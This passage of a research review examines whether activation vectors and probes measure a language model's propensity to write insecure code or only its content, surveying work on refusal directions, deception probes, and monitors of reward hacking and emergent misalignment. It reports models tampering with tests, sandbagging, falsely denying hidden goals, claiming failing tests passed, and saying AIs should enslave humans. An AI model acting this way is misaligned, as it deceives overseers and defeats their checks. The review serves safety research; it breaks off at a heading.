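Because grouping alone doesn't show what either direction does, Zhao and colleagues extracted a harmfulness direction at the end of the request and a refusal direction at the end of the prompt, then steered with each. Both made the models refuse harmless requests. In Llama 3, refusals reached 94% with the harmfulness direction and 100% with the refusal direction. Refusal rates could not distinguish the two directions, even though their cosine similarity was only about 0.1 in Llama 2.

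The researchers then changed the task so that the two directions would predict different words. After each request they added a question asking whether the request could cause harm, and told the model to answer "Certainly" if it could and "No" otherwise. Normally, judging a request harmful and being inclined to refuse both lead to a refusal. In the inverted task, a judgement of harm leads to "Certainly", while an inclination to refuse should still favour "No". The results for Qwen2 were:

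| Request | Usual answer | Steering | Effect on the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless | No | Towards harmfulness | Shifts to "Certainly" |
| Harmless | No | Towards refusal | Mostly stays "No" |
| Harmful | Certainly | Away from harmfulness | Shifts to "No" |
| Harmful | Certainly | Away from refusal | Mostly stays "Certainly" |

The usual checks on a trait vector don't include a test like this. A vector that raises the model's estimate of harm and a vector that only makes it refuse would both pass an ordinary steering test, but in this test they push the model's answer in opposite directions.

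The test has two weaknesses. First, "No" is itself a typical word for a refusal, so the refusal direction may only promote negative words. Zhao and colleagues accept something close to this when they say the direction represents surface-level refusal signals. Second, they applied the two directions to different tokens. They added the harmfulness direction to the tokens before the added question, but the refusal direction had almost no effect there, so they added it to every token of the prompt. This difference could explain part of the contrast, but it would not explain why the harmfulness direction changed the model's judgement both ways.

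Zhao and colleagues also fine-tuned models on 50 to 400 examples of complying with harmful requests. The models began to comply with new harmful requests, but their harmfulness scores hardly changed. A monitor based on these scores would have missed a large change in behaviour. Likewise, if the insecure-code vector mostly measured recognition of flaws, its readings on a fixed set of programs could stay the same while training made the model far more likely to write insecure code.

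The positions are harder to carry over to code. A refusal usually starts with the first token after the prompt, so the end of the prompt is just before the behaviour. For an unsafe query, the closest equivalent may be just before the database call.

Refusals are also much more uniform than vulnerabilities. In Qwen2, the refusal direction for requests involving hate, harassment and violence had an average cosine of 0.89 with the refusal directions for other categories of harm, while the harmfulness direction for the same category averaged 0.6 with its counterparts. In the inverted task, steering away from harmfulness with that category's own direction produced "No" for 100% of the category's requests, compared with 32% for the direction from political campaigning. Recognition of flaws may likewise vary between weakness classes. But nobody has shown that unsafe queries, hard-coded passwords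 and missing bounds checks share a single tendency, as refusals seem to.

### Angles between detecting and controlling directions

In *Perfect Detection, Failed Control*, Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (2026) measured the angle between the direction that best detects a behaviour and the direction that best controls it. In the small model Gemma 2 2B, they report about 0° for output format and about 83° for hallucination. Much of this difference comes from how they built the directions.

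The format test used JSON, a standard format for structured data, which Gemma always wrapped in the marks that set off a block of code unless prompted not to. A model's final matrix has a row for each token, and adding that row to an activation makes the token more likely. The researchers took the row for an opening brace, which starts clean JSON, and subtracted the row for the code-block marks. The resulting direction distinguished wrapped from clean output, and adding it at layers 20 to 25 removed the wrapping every time. The angle between the detecting and producing directions is 0° because the same vector was used for both. The difference in means between wrapped and clean examples was nearly at right angles to that vector.

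For hallucination, the researchers asked about things that don't exist, such as the capital of "Norlandia". A linear probe separated these questions from questions about real things perfectly from layer 5 onwards, yet Gemma still made up answers to about 70% of them. The researchers built both directions from rows of the final matrix:

- The detection direction averages the rows for "I", "Unfortunately", "There", "It" and "This", and subtracts the average for "The", "In", "Paris", "Tokyo" and "1".
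- The control direction averages the rows for "No", "cannot", "doesn't" and "I", and subtracts the average for "The", "Yes", "is" and "It".

Their cosine was 0.12, which gives the angle of 83°. Galeone and colleagues found values from 0.12 to 0.20 in four models, and almost the same value in Gemma before and after its training as an assistant. They treat this consistency as a property that models acquire in pretraining. But the word lists overlap. "I" counts positively in both directions, "The" counts negatively in both, and "It" has opposite signs. If the rows for different words were equally long and at right angles, the overlap alone would give

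$$\cos = \frac{0.05 + 0.05 - 0.05}{\sqrt{0.4 \times 0.5}} \approx 0.11$$

So most of the small positive cosine could come from three shared words, which would also explain why it barely changes between models.

The steering results are more informative than the angle. A difference in means between real and invented things detected the invented ones perfectly, but steering with it made Gemma refuse less and fabricate more. The control direction detected them only moderately well (AUROC about 0.7). However, the detection direction built from words gave some control, cutting fabrication from about 70% to about 40%. This is unsurprising, because it promotes words that often begin a cautious answer.

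Galeone and colleagues tried to close the gap by rotating the detection direction 15° towards the control direction:

$$d_{15} = \cos 15^\circ\, d_{\text{detect}} + \sin 15^\circ\, d_{\perp}$$

Here $d_{\perp}$ is the part of the control direction at right angles to the detection direction. On a harder set of questions, steering with $d_{15}$ raised refusals from 40% to 73% for obviously invented names and from 13% to 60% for subtler inventions, such as a fictitious treaty. It also made the model wrongly refuse one of 55 questions about real things.

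They describe this as a partial fix, but on the harder set they compared the rotated direction only with no steering. In a smaller test of 20 questions, the unrotated detection direction made the model refuse 85% of invented names and the rotated one 90%, a difference of one question. Steering therefore helped, but the rotation may have contributed little.

They also reject the idea that the angle predicts whether a behaviour can be steered. The cosine between the difference-in-means direction and the control direction was close to chance for both format and hallucination. A low cosine between an insecure-code vector and a direction found by reading vulnerable code would therefore be poor evidence that the first measures propensity and the second measures content.

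A comparison between models is more relevant to propensity. The gap between real and invented things along the detection direction was 12.8 times the gap along random directions in Gemma 2 9B, and 12.5 times in Llama 3.2 1B. Yet when asked about invented things, Gemma made up answers, while Llama refused every question. So two models can represent whether a thing is real about equally strongly and still behave in opposite ways. The same could be true of models that read flawed code.

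### Reading a concept and writing about it

Several other comparisons found different directions for detection and steering. *Spillover-Aware Multi-Value Steering for Pluralistic LLM Alignment* (2026) trained probes to detect which values a text emphasises and built separate directions to make Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct emphasise them. Both kinds worked, but the cosine similarities between the two kinds were only 0.01 to 0.09, no higher than for random directions. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) made a more careful comparison by testing a continuous range of directions while holding the side effects of steering constant. It found that the best direction for detecting a concept is not the best for steering it.

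A direction can both detect a behaviour and produce it, even if it isn't the best at either. *Toward universal steering and monitoring of AI models* (2025) found that directions useful for detecting a concept could also steer a model towards it. So a vector that detects vulnerable code may also affect how the model writes.

Nalagatla, Evana and Zhang (2026), in *The Signs Were Always There*, studied the individual numbers in the activation, which they call dimensions. To find the dimensions that read a concept, they gave the model single words and recorded whether each dimension was positive or negative. They selected the dimensions whose sign distinguished words for the concept from the rest of the vocabulary. To find how each dimension writes the concept, they summed the final matrix's rows for those words and took the sign of each dimension's total.

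The two sets of dimensions hardly overlapped, with rank correlations of 0.01 to 0.11 across four models. Reversing the reading signs made words for the concept less likely, but pushing them further in the expected direction did not make those words more likely. Adding the writing pattern in the middle layers, by contrast, made the concept appear in fluent text 60% to 77% of the time. For example, when the target was food, a model continued "Yesterday I went to the" with a trip to a supermarket.

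However, low overlap between the reading signs and the writing signs doesn't prove that reading and writing are separate abilities. The reading signs come from the middle of the model and the writing signs come from its final matrix, so later layers may translate a concept from one form into the other before the model produces a word. Reversing the reading signs also affected the output.

The bigger problem for insecure code is that "writing" a concept here means mentioning it, and a model can mention a vulnerability without choosing an unsafe query. Both sets of dimensions therefore concern content rather than propensity.

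*Reading Without a Reader* (2026) reaches the opposite conclusion, that a model's weights contain one coupled code for reading and writing. Its attempt to confirm this from the model's behaviour failed because its tests of production and comprehension were not independent. A model passed the production test if it chose the correct form over every other token, and the comprehension test if it ranked that form above a single competitor. For a single token, passing the first test guarantees passing the second, so the tests could never show production without comprehension. The same problem arises when testing for insecure code. If the safe query is a model's most likely next step, the model necessarily ranks it above the unsafe one. Comparing those two probabilities is therefore not an independent test of whether the model recognises the flaw, and researchers would have to ask it about the code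 separately.

### A readable variable that did not predict choices

A direction that responds to the right variable may still have no effect on the decision that variable should influence. People tend to take more risks after a paper loss, such as a fall in the price of shares they hold, than after a loss they have realized by selling, which economists call the realization effect. Walsh and Barkett (2026), in *Representation Without Control*, tested whether the language model Gemma 3 4B represents the distinction between paper and realized losses and whether that representation affects its choices.

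They subtracted the average activation on descriptions of open outcomes from the average on matched descriptions of closed ones, using 756 pairs. In new pairs, the closed description lay further along the resulting direction 91.1% of the time. The figure was 80.6% when the prompts also asked the model to choose a wager between 1 and 1,000 Swiss francs and a level of risk between 1 and 5.

The direction did not significantly predict the wagers once Walsh and Barkett controlled for features of the prompt, such as its subject and the amount of money involved. Without those controls, a reading one standard deviation higher went with a wager 84 francs higher. With them, the difference fell to 5 francs. Within matched pairs, changes in the reading had a correlation of 0.07 with changes in the wager and 0.001 with changes in the level of risk.

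Steering didn't reliably change the choices either. The median change was zero at every strength, and the mean wager rose slightly whether Walsh and Barkett steered towards closed outcomes or open ones. They conclude that a representation can be readable without controlling behaviour.

The steering result is weak evidence for this conclusion because the steering may have been too weak to affect much. When they asked Gemma to label each outcome as realized or paper, steering raised the share it called realized only from 14.0% to 19.8%. Without steering, Gemma's labels were 52% accurate, close to chance, and some prompts in this check repeated the instructions by mistake. They also steered at only one layer and one token position. When they gave 25 models the wager task without steering, the choices didn't follow the human pattern, so there may have been no realization effect for the direction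 to control.

The vanishing correlation is the more useful result for code. Requests that involve databases may raise both the readings on an insecure-code vector and the number of vulnerabilities, so the vector would seem to predict flaws across a mixed set of requests. Comparing different answers to the same request would remove this effect.

### Does an instruction to deceive reveal intent?

Natarajan and colleagues make the strongest published case that contrasting instructions capture a disposition. The choice of prompts explained 70.6% of the variation in their deception probes' performance, far more than the choice of facts did. They argue that switching from a prompt about white lies to one about concealment changes the intent, while switching from facts about whales to facts about history changes only the content. This would mean that the probes detect intent rather than content.

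The instruction is also content, so this doesn't follow. A probe that detected only mentions of deception in the prompt could produce the same pattern, since changing the facts would hardly affect it. The percentages also depend on how much the researchers varied each factor. Their prompts range from white lies to forgery, and a narrower range would probably have explained less.

In one of their examples, a prompt made the model a spokesperson for Boeing and told it to emphasise safety, even if this meant omitting information. An airline executive then asked whether the company had known about software faults before two crashes. The model answered truthfully, but the probe with the default prompts flagged the answer as deceptive. The probe may have been responding to a situation in which the model had a reason to lie. A probe trained on prompts about overt lies correctly classified the answer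 as honest.

*Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (2026) found more generally that its probes detected whether the model was working under a deceptive prompt, not whether it had deceived anyone. The paper suggests that the probes could still serve as monitors of intent, because they would flag a model with deceptive instructions even when its answer was correct. But this only works if following a deceptive instruction counts as intent. For insecure code, such a probe would flag a request for a deliberately vulnerable classroom example and could miss a careless model given an ordinary request.

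Some results suggest that the probes detect more than an instruction. Natarajan and colleagues also trained probes on contrasts unrelated to deception, such as joking and protecting privacy. Their scores formed a separate cluster, so the deception probes don't simply respond to any unusual instruction. The researchers then generated test answers for 16 types of deception, using prompts with new wording. The probe for the matching type ranked among the top three for 8 of the 16 types, compared with about 3 expected by chance. This is evidence that the probes don't just respond to exact wording, but the test prompts still told the model to deceive. Luikham's steering results are stronger evidence because they came from scenarios without such instructions.

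*Telling FIBS* (2026) tests models whose hidden goals came from training rather than from the prompt. When a user asked such a model whether it had a hidden goal, it falsely said no. Probes distinguished these false denials well from honest denials of goals the model did not have. An instruction to deceive in the prompt can't explain this result. However, the probes may detect that the model believes its statement is false rather than that it intends to deceive.

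The one clear exception was a model trained to do badly at mathematics on purpose. The probe's AUROC for its denials was only 0.63, but rose to 0.93 when the prompt included an example of the hidden behaviour. The researchers argue that the probe was working correctly and that the model may not have believed it had the goal until it saw the example. If they are right, the probe could not detect the model's tendency from its denials because the model did not represent that tendency as its own.

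Insecure code often raises the same difficulty. A model can write an unsafe query because it learned from careless examples, without intending harm or recognising the flaw. Its propensity to write insecure code would be high by the definition used here, but it would score low on a vector that captured only deliberate sabotage.

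## Do activations before the code is written predict what the model will write?

Prediction can test for propensity without depending on whether the model recognises its own flaws. A researcher records the model's activations along the vector before it writes any code, lets it finish, and checks whether they were higher for the answers that turned out to be vulnerable. A vector for propensity should predict those answers better than chance. If the requests contain no clues about which answers will be vulnerable, a vector that only detects vulnerabilities in text should not, because the model has not yet written any flawed code.

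### Probes trained on reasoning and on final answers

*Predicting Future Behaviors in Reasoning Models Enables Better Steering* (Kortukov, Komorowski et al., 2026) reports such a test on four open models with 8 to 32 billion parameters. These models write out their reasoning before they answer, which leaves time to predict the answer. The paper distinguishes detection features, which respond to a behaviour in existing text, from prediction features, which represent the model's tendency to behave that way later.

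Each of the six datasets treats a behaviour as either present or absent. Three consist of multiple-choice questions about whether the model would take a smaller reward sooner, resist a shutdown, or put money first. In the other three, the model writes freely, and the researchers check whether it complies with a harmful request, follows an instruction planted in the text it is working on, or sides with a user whom an online forum judged to be in the wrong.

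With ten responses per prompt, between 23% and 88% of prompts produced both outcomes, depending on the model and dataset. To trace how a response moved towards one outcome, the researchers cut it after each sentence, had the model complete each fragment at least ten times, and recorded how often the behaviour appeared. They labelled each sentence with the resulting probability of the behaviour from that point on. Small differences in wording could change this probability considerably. For one harmful request, a response that began "Okay, so I need to" had a 70% chance of ending in compliance, compared with 40% for one that began "Alright, so I need to".

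A linear probe, trained on 100 prompts and tested on another 100, then estimated these probabilities from the activation at the end of each sentence. Its accuracy at predicting whether the behaviour was more likely than not ranged from 64% to 91% across the 24 combinations of model and dataset, and exceeded 70% in 20 of them. Its probability estimates were typically off by 20 to 30 percentage points on the multiple-choice datasets and by 10 to 20 on the others.

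Kortukov and colleagues trained a second probe the same way, but only on activations from the final answers, where the behaviour is already in the text. On all six datasets, this probe was clearly worse than the first at predicting the outcome from the reasoning. The gap narrowed towards the end of the reasoning and roughly disappeared in the final answer. They conclude that detecting a behaviour and predicting it rely on different representations in the model.

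The result is stronger evidence for a practical distinction than for a difference in representation. A probe trained on final answers also learns a cutoff that suits final answers. Suppose its readings on final answers average 2 without the behaviour and 6 with it, so it puts the cutoff at 4. If the readings during reasoning are 1 and 3, the direction still ranks the two cases correctly, but the probe predicts "no" for both. Its accuracy and average error would be poor even though the same direction separates the cases at both stages. Comparing how well the two probes rank unfinished responses would avoid this problem.

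The better probe may also rely on content. A model that is going to refuse may already have written that the request looks dangerous, and a probe could pick this up from the reasoning. Kortukov and colleagues compared their probe with random guessing and with always predicting the dataset's average, but neither baseline uses the text. *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026), which predicts what happens next in a story, includes a suitable control that uses only features of the visible text, such as its length, its words and a numerical summary of the last three sentences. If activations predict an outcome better than such features do, they probably hold information that isn't obvious from the text.

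The same researchers used their probes to steer the models without changing any activations. The model writes ten candidates for its next sentence, and the system keeps the one with the highest or lowest predicted probability of the behaviour. In DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, this raised the share of answers that chose the quick, smaller reward from 46.2% to 88.9%, or lowered it to 5.1%. All ten candidates continue the same text, so the content of the prompt can't explain why the probe scored the candidates differently, though the content of the candidates themselves could.

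### What this means for an average over the answer

By this distinction, an insecure-code vector averaged over the answer's tokens would count as a detection feature. It might perfectly separate secure from insecure programs once they are written, yet be little help in predicting whether the model will write an insecure one.

A vector that predicts poorly could still be useful for steering. Kortukov and colleagues also computed difference-in-means vectors from final answers and added them during generation. In QwQ-32B, this usually changed behaviour more than choosing between candidate sentences did. In gpt-oss-20b, it broke almost all the responses on three of the six datasets.

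Researchers could instead build an insecure-code vector from activations that precede the flaw. They would give the model ordinary requests that don't ask for a flaw, cut its answers off at several points before the database call, have the model complete each fragment many times, and scan the completions for flaws. The vector would be the average activation at points where flaws were likely to follow minus the average where they were unlikely. At the end of the prompt, all answers to a request share the same activation, so the label there would be the model's rate of flaws on that request.

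This takes much more compute than the usual recipe. With 200 requests, five cuts in each answer and 100 completions per cut, the model would have to write 100,000 programs. But each model would need to do this only once, and the resulting labels would measure its propensity to write insecure code.

### Monitors for reward hacking in code

Research on reward hacking has come closer to this kind of test than research on vulnerabilities has. A coding model hacks its reward when it passes the tests without doing the task, for example by deleting a test that its program fails. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Realistic Scenarios Through Representation Engineering* (2026) reports that a difference in means is enough to monitor such behaviour, and steers the model only when the monitor's reading passes a threshold. What such a monitor measures depends heavily on how researchers label its training examples.

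In *Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations*, Wilhelm, Wittkopp and Kao (2026) labelled activations by the model that produced them. They fine-tuned one version of each of three models on examples of reward hacking and another on ordinary instructions, then trained classifiers to tell the two versions' activations apart. They also tested the classifiers on new versions of the models, whose training data contained 5%, 10%, 50% or 90% hacking examples. The classifiers' average score generally rose with that percentage.

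In one respect these labels suit a test of propensity well. They describe the model rather than the answer, so every answer from the hacking version counts as positive, even an honest one. But the two versions differ in every way their training data did, including style, and they write different text for the monitor to read. During reasoning, the signal was strongest early in Llama and late in Qwen, so a reading at a single fixed point could miss it in one of them.

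In *HACKTRACE*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) collected 173,561 attempts by Qwen3-8B at programming problems, each with up to three rounds of edits and test results, and labelled each attempt by what the model did. Their main label marks any attempted shortcut, such as altering the tests or hard-coding the expected outputs. A second label marks only shortcuts that worked, meaning the program passed the visible tests but failed a hidden set.

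The choice of label made a large difference when the model could edit the tests. Jiang and colleagues measured how often a monitor scored a shortcut higher than an honest attempt at the same problem. Monitors trained to detect attempted shortcuts scored the shortcut higher 95% to 99.8% of the time. Six of the seven monitors trained to detect only successful shortcuts did so less than half the time, because their training had treated failed shortcuts as negative examples. Similarly, if the filter for an insecure-code vector keeps only vulnerable programs that also work, the vector may partly represent working code.

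Comparing attempts at the same problem also stops a monitor from scoring well merely by recognising problems that invite cheating. It does not remove the content of the answer, and here that content was almost sufficient. A classifier that used only 22 features of the finished files reached an AUROC of 0.985, against 0.987 for the best monitor that used only activations from the model's writing. The more relevant results are those from unfinished code. The table gives the AUROC of that activation monitor at different points in the model's last round of writing:

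| Share of the last round written | Model may edit the tests | Tests are read-only |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.887 | 0.623 |
| 25% | 0.896 | 0.716 |
| 50% | 0.940 | 0.873 |
| 75% | 0.950 | 0.946 |
| 90% | 0.975 | 0.995 |
| 100% | 0.981 | 0.997 |

When the tests were read-only, the monitor began not far above chance and improved as the code appeared, as we would expect if it mostly detects a shortcut in the text. When the tests were editable, its early scores were high, which looks more like prediction, but the context still included earlier rounds that may already have contained a shortcut. Jiang and colleagues say that these results do not establish that the monitor detects a shortcut before the model takes it.

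They also tested whether the monitor depended on the prompt. The original prompt told the model to pass the tests "by any means necessary" and, in the read-only version, described hard-coding as acceptable. Without this permission, the rate of shortcuts with read-only tests fell from 22% to 0.9%. At the same threshold, the monitor caught 73% of the 37 remaining shortcuts and flagged 0.1% of the honest attempts. So it can detect shortcuts without the permission in the prompt, although 37 cases are too few for a precise estimate.

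### A direction built without examples of the behaviour

If a direction's training examples don't contain a behaviour, the direction can't predict that behaviour by recognising it from those examples. *Breaking Bad* (Fischl-Lanzoni, Pandey and colleagues, 2026) built such a direction for reward hacking. Three models wrote stories about 50 tasks, such as tuning a piano or recovering data from a corrupted backup, in which the work went either well or badly. The stories contained no cheating, and the models had instructions not to use emotional words or state outright how the task was going. The direction is the average activation over the "going badly" stories minus the average over the "going well" ones, after removing the main components of variation in neutral dialogues.

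To check what the projection measured, the researchers showed the models a message saying that a fix had failed the tests for the Nth time and that the run had taken M seconds. The projection rose with the number of failures, levelling off at around ten, but did not rise comparably with the number of seconds.

They then gave Qwen3.6-27B a coding task whose tests contradicted each other, so it could pass only by cheating. In the ten turns before the model first tampered with the tests, the average projection rose from 3.8% to 6.1% of the activation's length. In runs without cheating, it rose by only 0.2 percentage points. The size of a run's rise separated the two groups with an AUROC of 0.77. The projection's level predicted cheating poorly, since 73% of the runs without cheating at some point reached the level at which other runs cheated. A monitor for insecure code may likewise need to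 track changes within a session instead of applying one threshold to every request.

*Before the Choice* (2026) points out that a model can encode possible outcomes without using them, so Fischl-Lanzoni and colleagues also steered Qwen along the direction. On a task where Qwen cheated in 97% of runs, subtracting the vector at a moderate strength reduced cheating to 39%. On another task, adding it raised cheating from 41% to 87%. On the first task, a random vector had no effect, and a vector for desperation reduced cheating only to 64%.

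At the moderate strength, the model still recognised that the tests were impossible to satisfy but kept trying honest fixes for longer. At twice that strength, it stopped cheating altogether, but in 13 of 20 runs it repeatedly claimed that failing tests had passed. It stopped cheating because it failed to register what had happened. Even the moderate strength was about ten times the natural rise before a hack, so the natural state probably explains only part of the cheating.

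Results were weaker in the other two models. In Gemma-4-31B, steering changed the rate of cheating on one task but not on another, where it was unclear whether the model interpreted the shortcut as forbidden. In GPT-OSS-20B, subtracting the vector reduced cheating from 18.7% to 4.0%, but the vector's readings were as high in runs that failed without cheating as in runs that cheated. The readings therefore tracked failure and did not predict whether the model would cheat in response.

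A comparable direction for insecure code might be derived from stories about people who work in a hurry or copy what their colleagues did. If it predicted vulnerabilities on ordinary requests, it could not be doing so by recognizing flawed code. But the "going badly" direction still responds to content, because it rises when the context reports failed tests. It appears to reflect a situation that makes cheating more likely.

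### Insecure code already in the context

Existing vulnerabilities in a project's code can make a model more likely to write new ones. Sun, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases*, tested this with coding agents, models that can explore and edit a project's files. They gave each agent the same task several times and varied only the security of the existing code.

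In 96 of the tasks, the agent had to write a new web application in a folder next to others that it did not need. Compared with having no neighbours, the share of applications that were correct and secure was on average 3.4 percentage points lower with insecure neighbours and 4.4 points higher with secure ones. The researchers also made 20 pairs of tasks from real C and C++ projects. The agent had to fill in a missing piece of code, and similar code elsewhere either included a safety check or lacked it. The average gap between secure and insecure surroundings was 35.4 points across five agents. GPT-5.6 Sol wrote secure code in 91% of attempts with secure surroundings and 42% with insecure ones.

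The new flaws mostly belonged to the same weakness class as the old ones. Neighbours whose flaws could not occur in the new application had small and inconsistent effects, even when the prompt told the agent to follow the existing style. So the agents seem to have copied particular patterns rather than simply becoming careless after reading bad code. When asked to explain a flawed choice, they said in 76.5% of cases that they had followed similar code elsewhere.

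Three of the agents were also asked whether the flawed C and C++ code they had just written contained any bugs, and they identified the flaw in 69.9% of cases on average. That question invites a search for bugs, and without it, no agent warned the user about the flaw in more than 11.8% of cases. This is direct evidence that a model can recognise a vulnerability and still write it.

An earlier experiment found no such effect of context. *SoK* (2025), a review of security problems in AI coding tools, gave models 200 functions covering 75 weakness classes, in either vulnerable or patched form. Seeing the patched code did not make the models reproduce the vulnerabilities less often. One function may be too weak an example to change what a model writes. In Sun and colleagues' web tasks, the effect grew as neighbouring applications increased from one to five, at least when the prompt told the agents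 to follow the existing style.

If insecure code in the context does raise the rate of flaws, a pure content vector can pass the prediction test. Suppose a vector gives a reading of 1 when the repository contains insecure code and 0 when it doesn't, and half the tasks come from each kind of repository. With GPT-5.6 Sol's rates, and counting every attempt that wasn't secure as flawed, 58% of programs are flawed in the insecure repositories and 9% in the secure ones. The insecure repositories then supply 87% of the flawed programs and 32% of the secure ones, so

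$$\text{AUROC} = \frac{1 + 0.87 - 0.32}{2} \approx 0.77$$

This vector contains no information about the model, yet it predicts flaws before the agent has written any code. It would give the same readings for an agent that ignored the surrounding code. Within a single repository, every task gets the same reading, so the AUROC drops to 0.5.

An apparent plan to write a flaw can also come from vulnerable code already in the prompt. *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (2025) counts a feature as planning only if it represents a later token and affects the text leading up to that token. The token must also be absent from the prompt, because otherwise the model may just be attending to the existing copy. So when the repository already contains an unsafe query, an early representation of one doesn't by itself show that the model plans to write it.

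### Prediction with the context held fixed

Researchers have to hold the context fixed to show that a vector predicts flaws for reasons other than the context's content. They then can't use a reading at the end of a single prompt to compare the answers to that prompt, because all the answers share the same reading.

One way around this is to take readings after the model has written part of its answer but before the unsafe line. The readings can then differ because the partial answers differ. But a comment in the partial answer, such as "quick version for testing", might predict a flaw just as well as the vector does, so the vector would have to outperform a classifier that uses only the text so far.

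Another way is to change the prompt so slightly that its security content stays the same. *Minimal Prompt Perturbations Lead to Code Vulnerabilities* (2026) could support this comparison. It makes small changes to coding prompts for three code models with 30 to 70 billion parameters, and trains probes on the last token of each prompt to predict whether the code will work and be secure. A probe tested across all the prompts could succeed by detecting programming languages or weakness classes that tend to produce flaws. Testing it only on variants of the same task would rule this out.

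Researchers can also give the same text to two models, one that often writes insecure code in response and one that seldom does. Any difference in the readings must then come from the models. The comparison is valid only if the vector represents the same thing in both, which is more plausible for two versions of one model than for two unrelated models.

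## What do models fine-tuned on insecure code show about narrow and broad directions?

Comparing a vector's readings on identical text requires two versions of one model, one of which writes insecure code far more often than the other. Fine-tuning can produce such a pair, but training on insecure code can also make a model misbehave well outside programming. A higher reading could therefore come from a narrow habit of writing insecure code or from a broad shift towards malice.

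### The insecure-code models

In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley, Tan and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 ordinary programming requests, such as one for a function that copies a file, paired with vulnerable answers. The answers contained only code and never mentioned the flaws. Afterwards, the model wrote vulnerable code more than 80% of the time on a validation set of similar requests.

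The fine-tuned model also gave misaligned answers 20% of the time to a selected set of questions unrelated to code, compared with 0% for the original GPT-4o. For example, it claimed that AIs should enslave humans. The researchers named this broad effect of narrow training emergent misalignment. The effect was weaker in the open model Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, at about 5%.

They also trained control models on two altered versions of the dataset:

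| Training data | User's request | Assistant's answer | Misaligned answers in the main tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insecure | An ordinary programming task | Flawed code with no warning | 20% |
| Secure | The same task | Safe code | None |
| Educational | Insecure code for a legitimate reason, such as a security class | The same flawed code | None |

The educational data contain the same flawed code as the insecure data, so exposure to vulnerabilities alone cannot explain the broad misalignment. The datasets differ in the intention they imply. An assistant that provides a flawed login page without comment looks careless or hostile, but it is doing what the user asked if the user requested the page for a security class.

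A researcher could test an insecure-code vector by giving all three models the same ordinary coding requests and taking the reading before any code appears. A vector that responds only to flaws or security talk in the text should read about the same in each model, because the prompts are identical and contain neither. A vector for malice should read higher only in the insecure model. A vector for propensity should read higher in models that write flaws more often when tested. How often the educational model does so is the main unknown, because it may have learned to write flaws either only on request or whenever it writes code.

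The experiments below mostly start from the other end. They derive a direction from the fine-tuned models and then ask what it does.

### The difference between two models

The simplest such direction is the average activation of the fine-tuned model minus that of the original on the same prompts:

$$v = \bar{h}^{\text{tuned}} - \bar{h}^{\text{original}}$$

Syed (2026), in *Actionable Activation Directions for Detecting and Mitigating Emergent Misalignment*, computed the direction for four small models from different families, each fine-tuned on the insecure-code dataset, using activations at the last token of each of 115 prompts, before the model answered. At the final layer, the direction separated the fine-tuned model's activations from the original model's with 99.6% accuracy in every family.

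To measure behaviour, Syed counted "code spillover", which means answers that contain code, code-like syntax or explicit references to insecure programming. Only 15 of the 115 prompts were about coding. The table shows how many answers had spillover, with and without steering:

| Model | Original | Original, direction added | Fine-tuned | Fine-tuned, direction subtracted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 4 | 14 | 70 | 32 |
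| Llama-3.2-1B | 4 | 4 | 83 | 32 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 4 | 4 | 49 | 28 |
| Ministral-3-3B | 4 | 4 | 55 | 17 |

Subtracting the direction reduced spillover in all four fine-tuned models. Random vectors of the same length had almost no effect in Qwen, Llama and Ministral, so the reduction in those models was specific to this direction. In Gemma, the result depended on which random vector Syed used. But adding the direction to the original models did little, so the direction seems to capture only part of what fine-tuning changed.

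Spillover is a poor measure of insecure code because it doesn't record whether the code has a flaw. A model that had only learned to answer everything in Python would score highly. There is some evidence that the models learned more than this. The fine-tuned Qwen model had spillover in 42 of 47 answers to prompts about power, deception and manipulation, but in only 15 of 30 answers to harmless questions and neutral reasoning problems. The other three models showed smaller gaps in the same direction. But questions about deception may also lead models to mention insecure programming, which counts as spillover.

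Fine-tuning on secure code should show how much of the direction comes from learning to write code. Syed ran this control on Qwen and reports an accuracy of 50.0% and an effect size of 0.0, compared with 95.5 for insecure code, and concludes that the direction reflects the content of the training data. The zero is suspicious. The gap between the two models' average activations along $v$ is

$$\frac{v}{\lVert v \rVert} \cdot \left(\bar{h}^{\text{tuned}} - \bar{h}^{\text{original}}\right) = \lVert v \rVert$$

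which is positive whenever the averages differ at all. An effect size of 0.0 therefore means that training on secure code left the average activation almost unchanged. This would be surprising after fine-tuning with the same settings, and a failure to load the fine-tuned weights would give the same result. Informal measurements on other models found a common shift in activations after narrow fine-tuning even when the model stayed aligned. The control needs repeating before it can support Syed's conclusion.

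Syed also tried to transfer directions between model families, using a linear map fitted to predict one model's activations from another's. In 6 of the 12 pairings, the transferred direction reduced spillover by 13 to 46 answers. But in each of the six, at least one control direction, such as a random vector, achieved at least half the reduction. One of these pairings steered the fine-tuned Qwen model, on which random vectors had almost no effect in the earlier test. The transferred vectors were probably longer, so the random vectors matched to them were longer too and disrupted the model more. A transferred vector may therefore steer a model from another family without representing anything the two models share.

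Cao, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment*, computed the same kind of difference on coding requests, where an insecure-code vector most needs to work. They ran the original and fine-tuned Qwen3.5-27B on the 6,000 training requests without the answers, and averaged each model's activations over the tokens of each prompt. The prompts contained no flawed code and no instruction to write any. Even so, adding the resulting vectors to the original model produced harmful answers in all 16 categories of two safety benchmarks. The overall rate of harmful answers was higher than in the fine-tuned model, and these answers contained less unsolicited code.

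So the change that fine-tuning makes to the model's state as it reads a coding request isn't confined to code. But the vectors could work largely by making the model refuse less, rather than by making it malicious. The benchmarks consist of harmful requests, so a model can score as misaligned simply by complying. Betley and colleagues found that a model trained to accept harmful requests behaved quite differently from their insecure model, and Cao and colleagues cite work in which random vectors weakened refusal.

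The difference between a fine-tuned model and its original also includes everything else the training taught, such as answering with bare Python code. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) uses a comparison in which shifts due only to the training domain cancel out. For insecure code, subtracting the model fine-tuned on secure code instead of the original would have much the same effect, because both fine-tuned models learned to reply with code alone, but only the insecure one learned to put flaws in it.

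### A toxic persona

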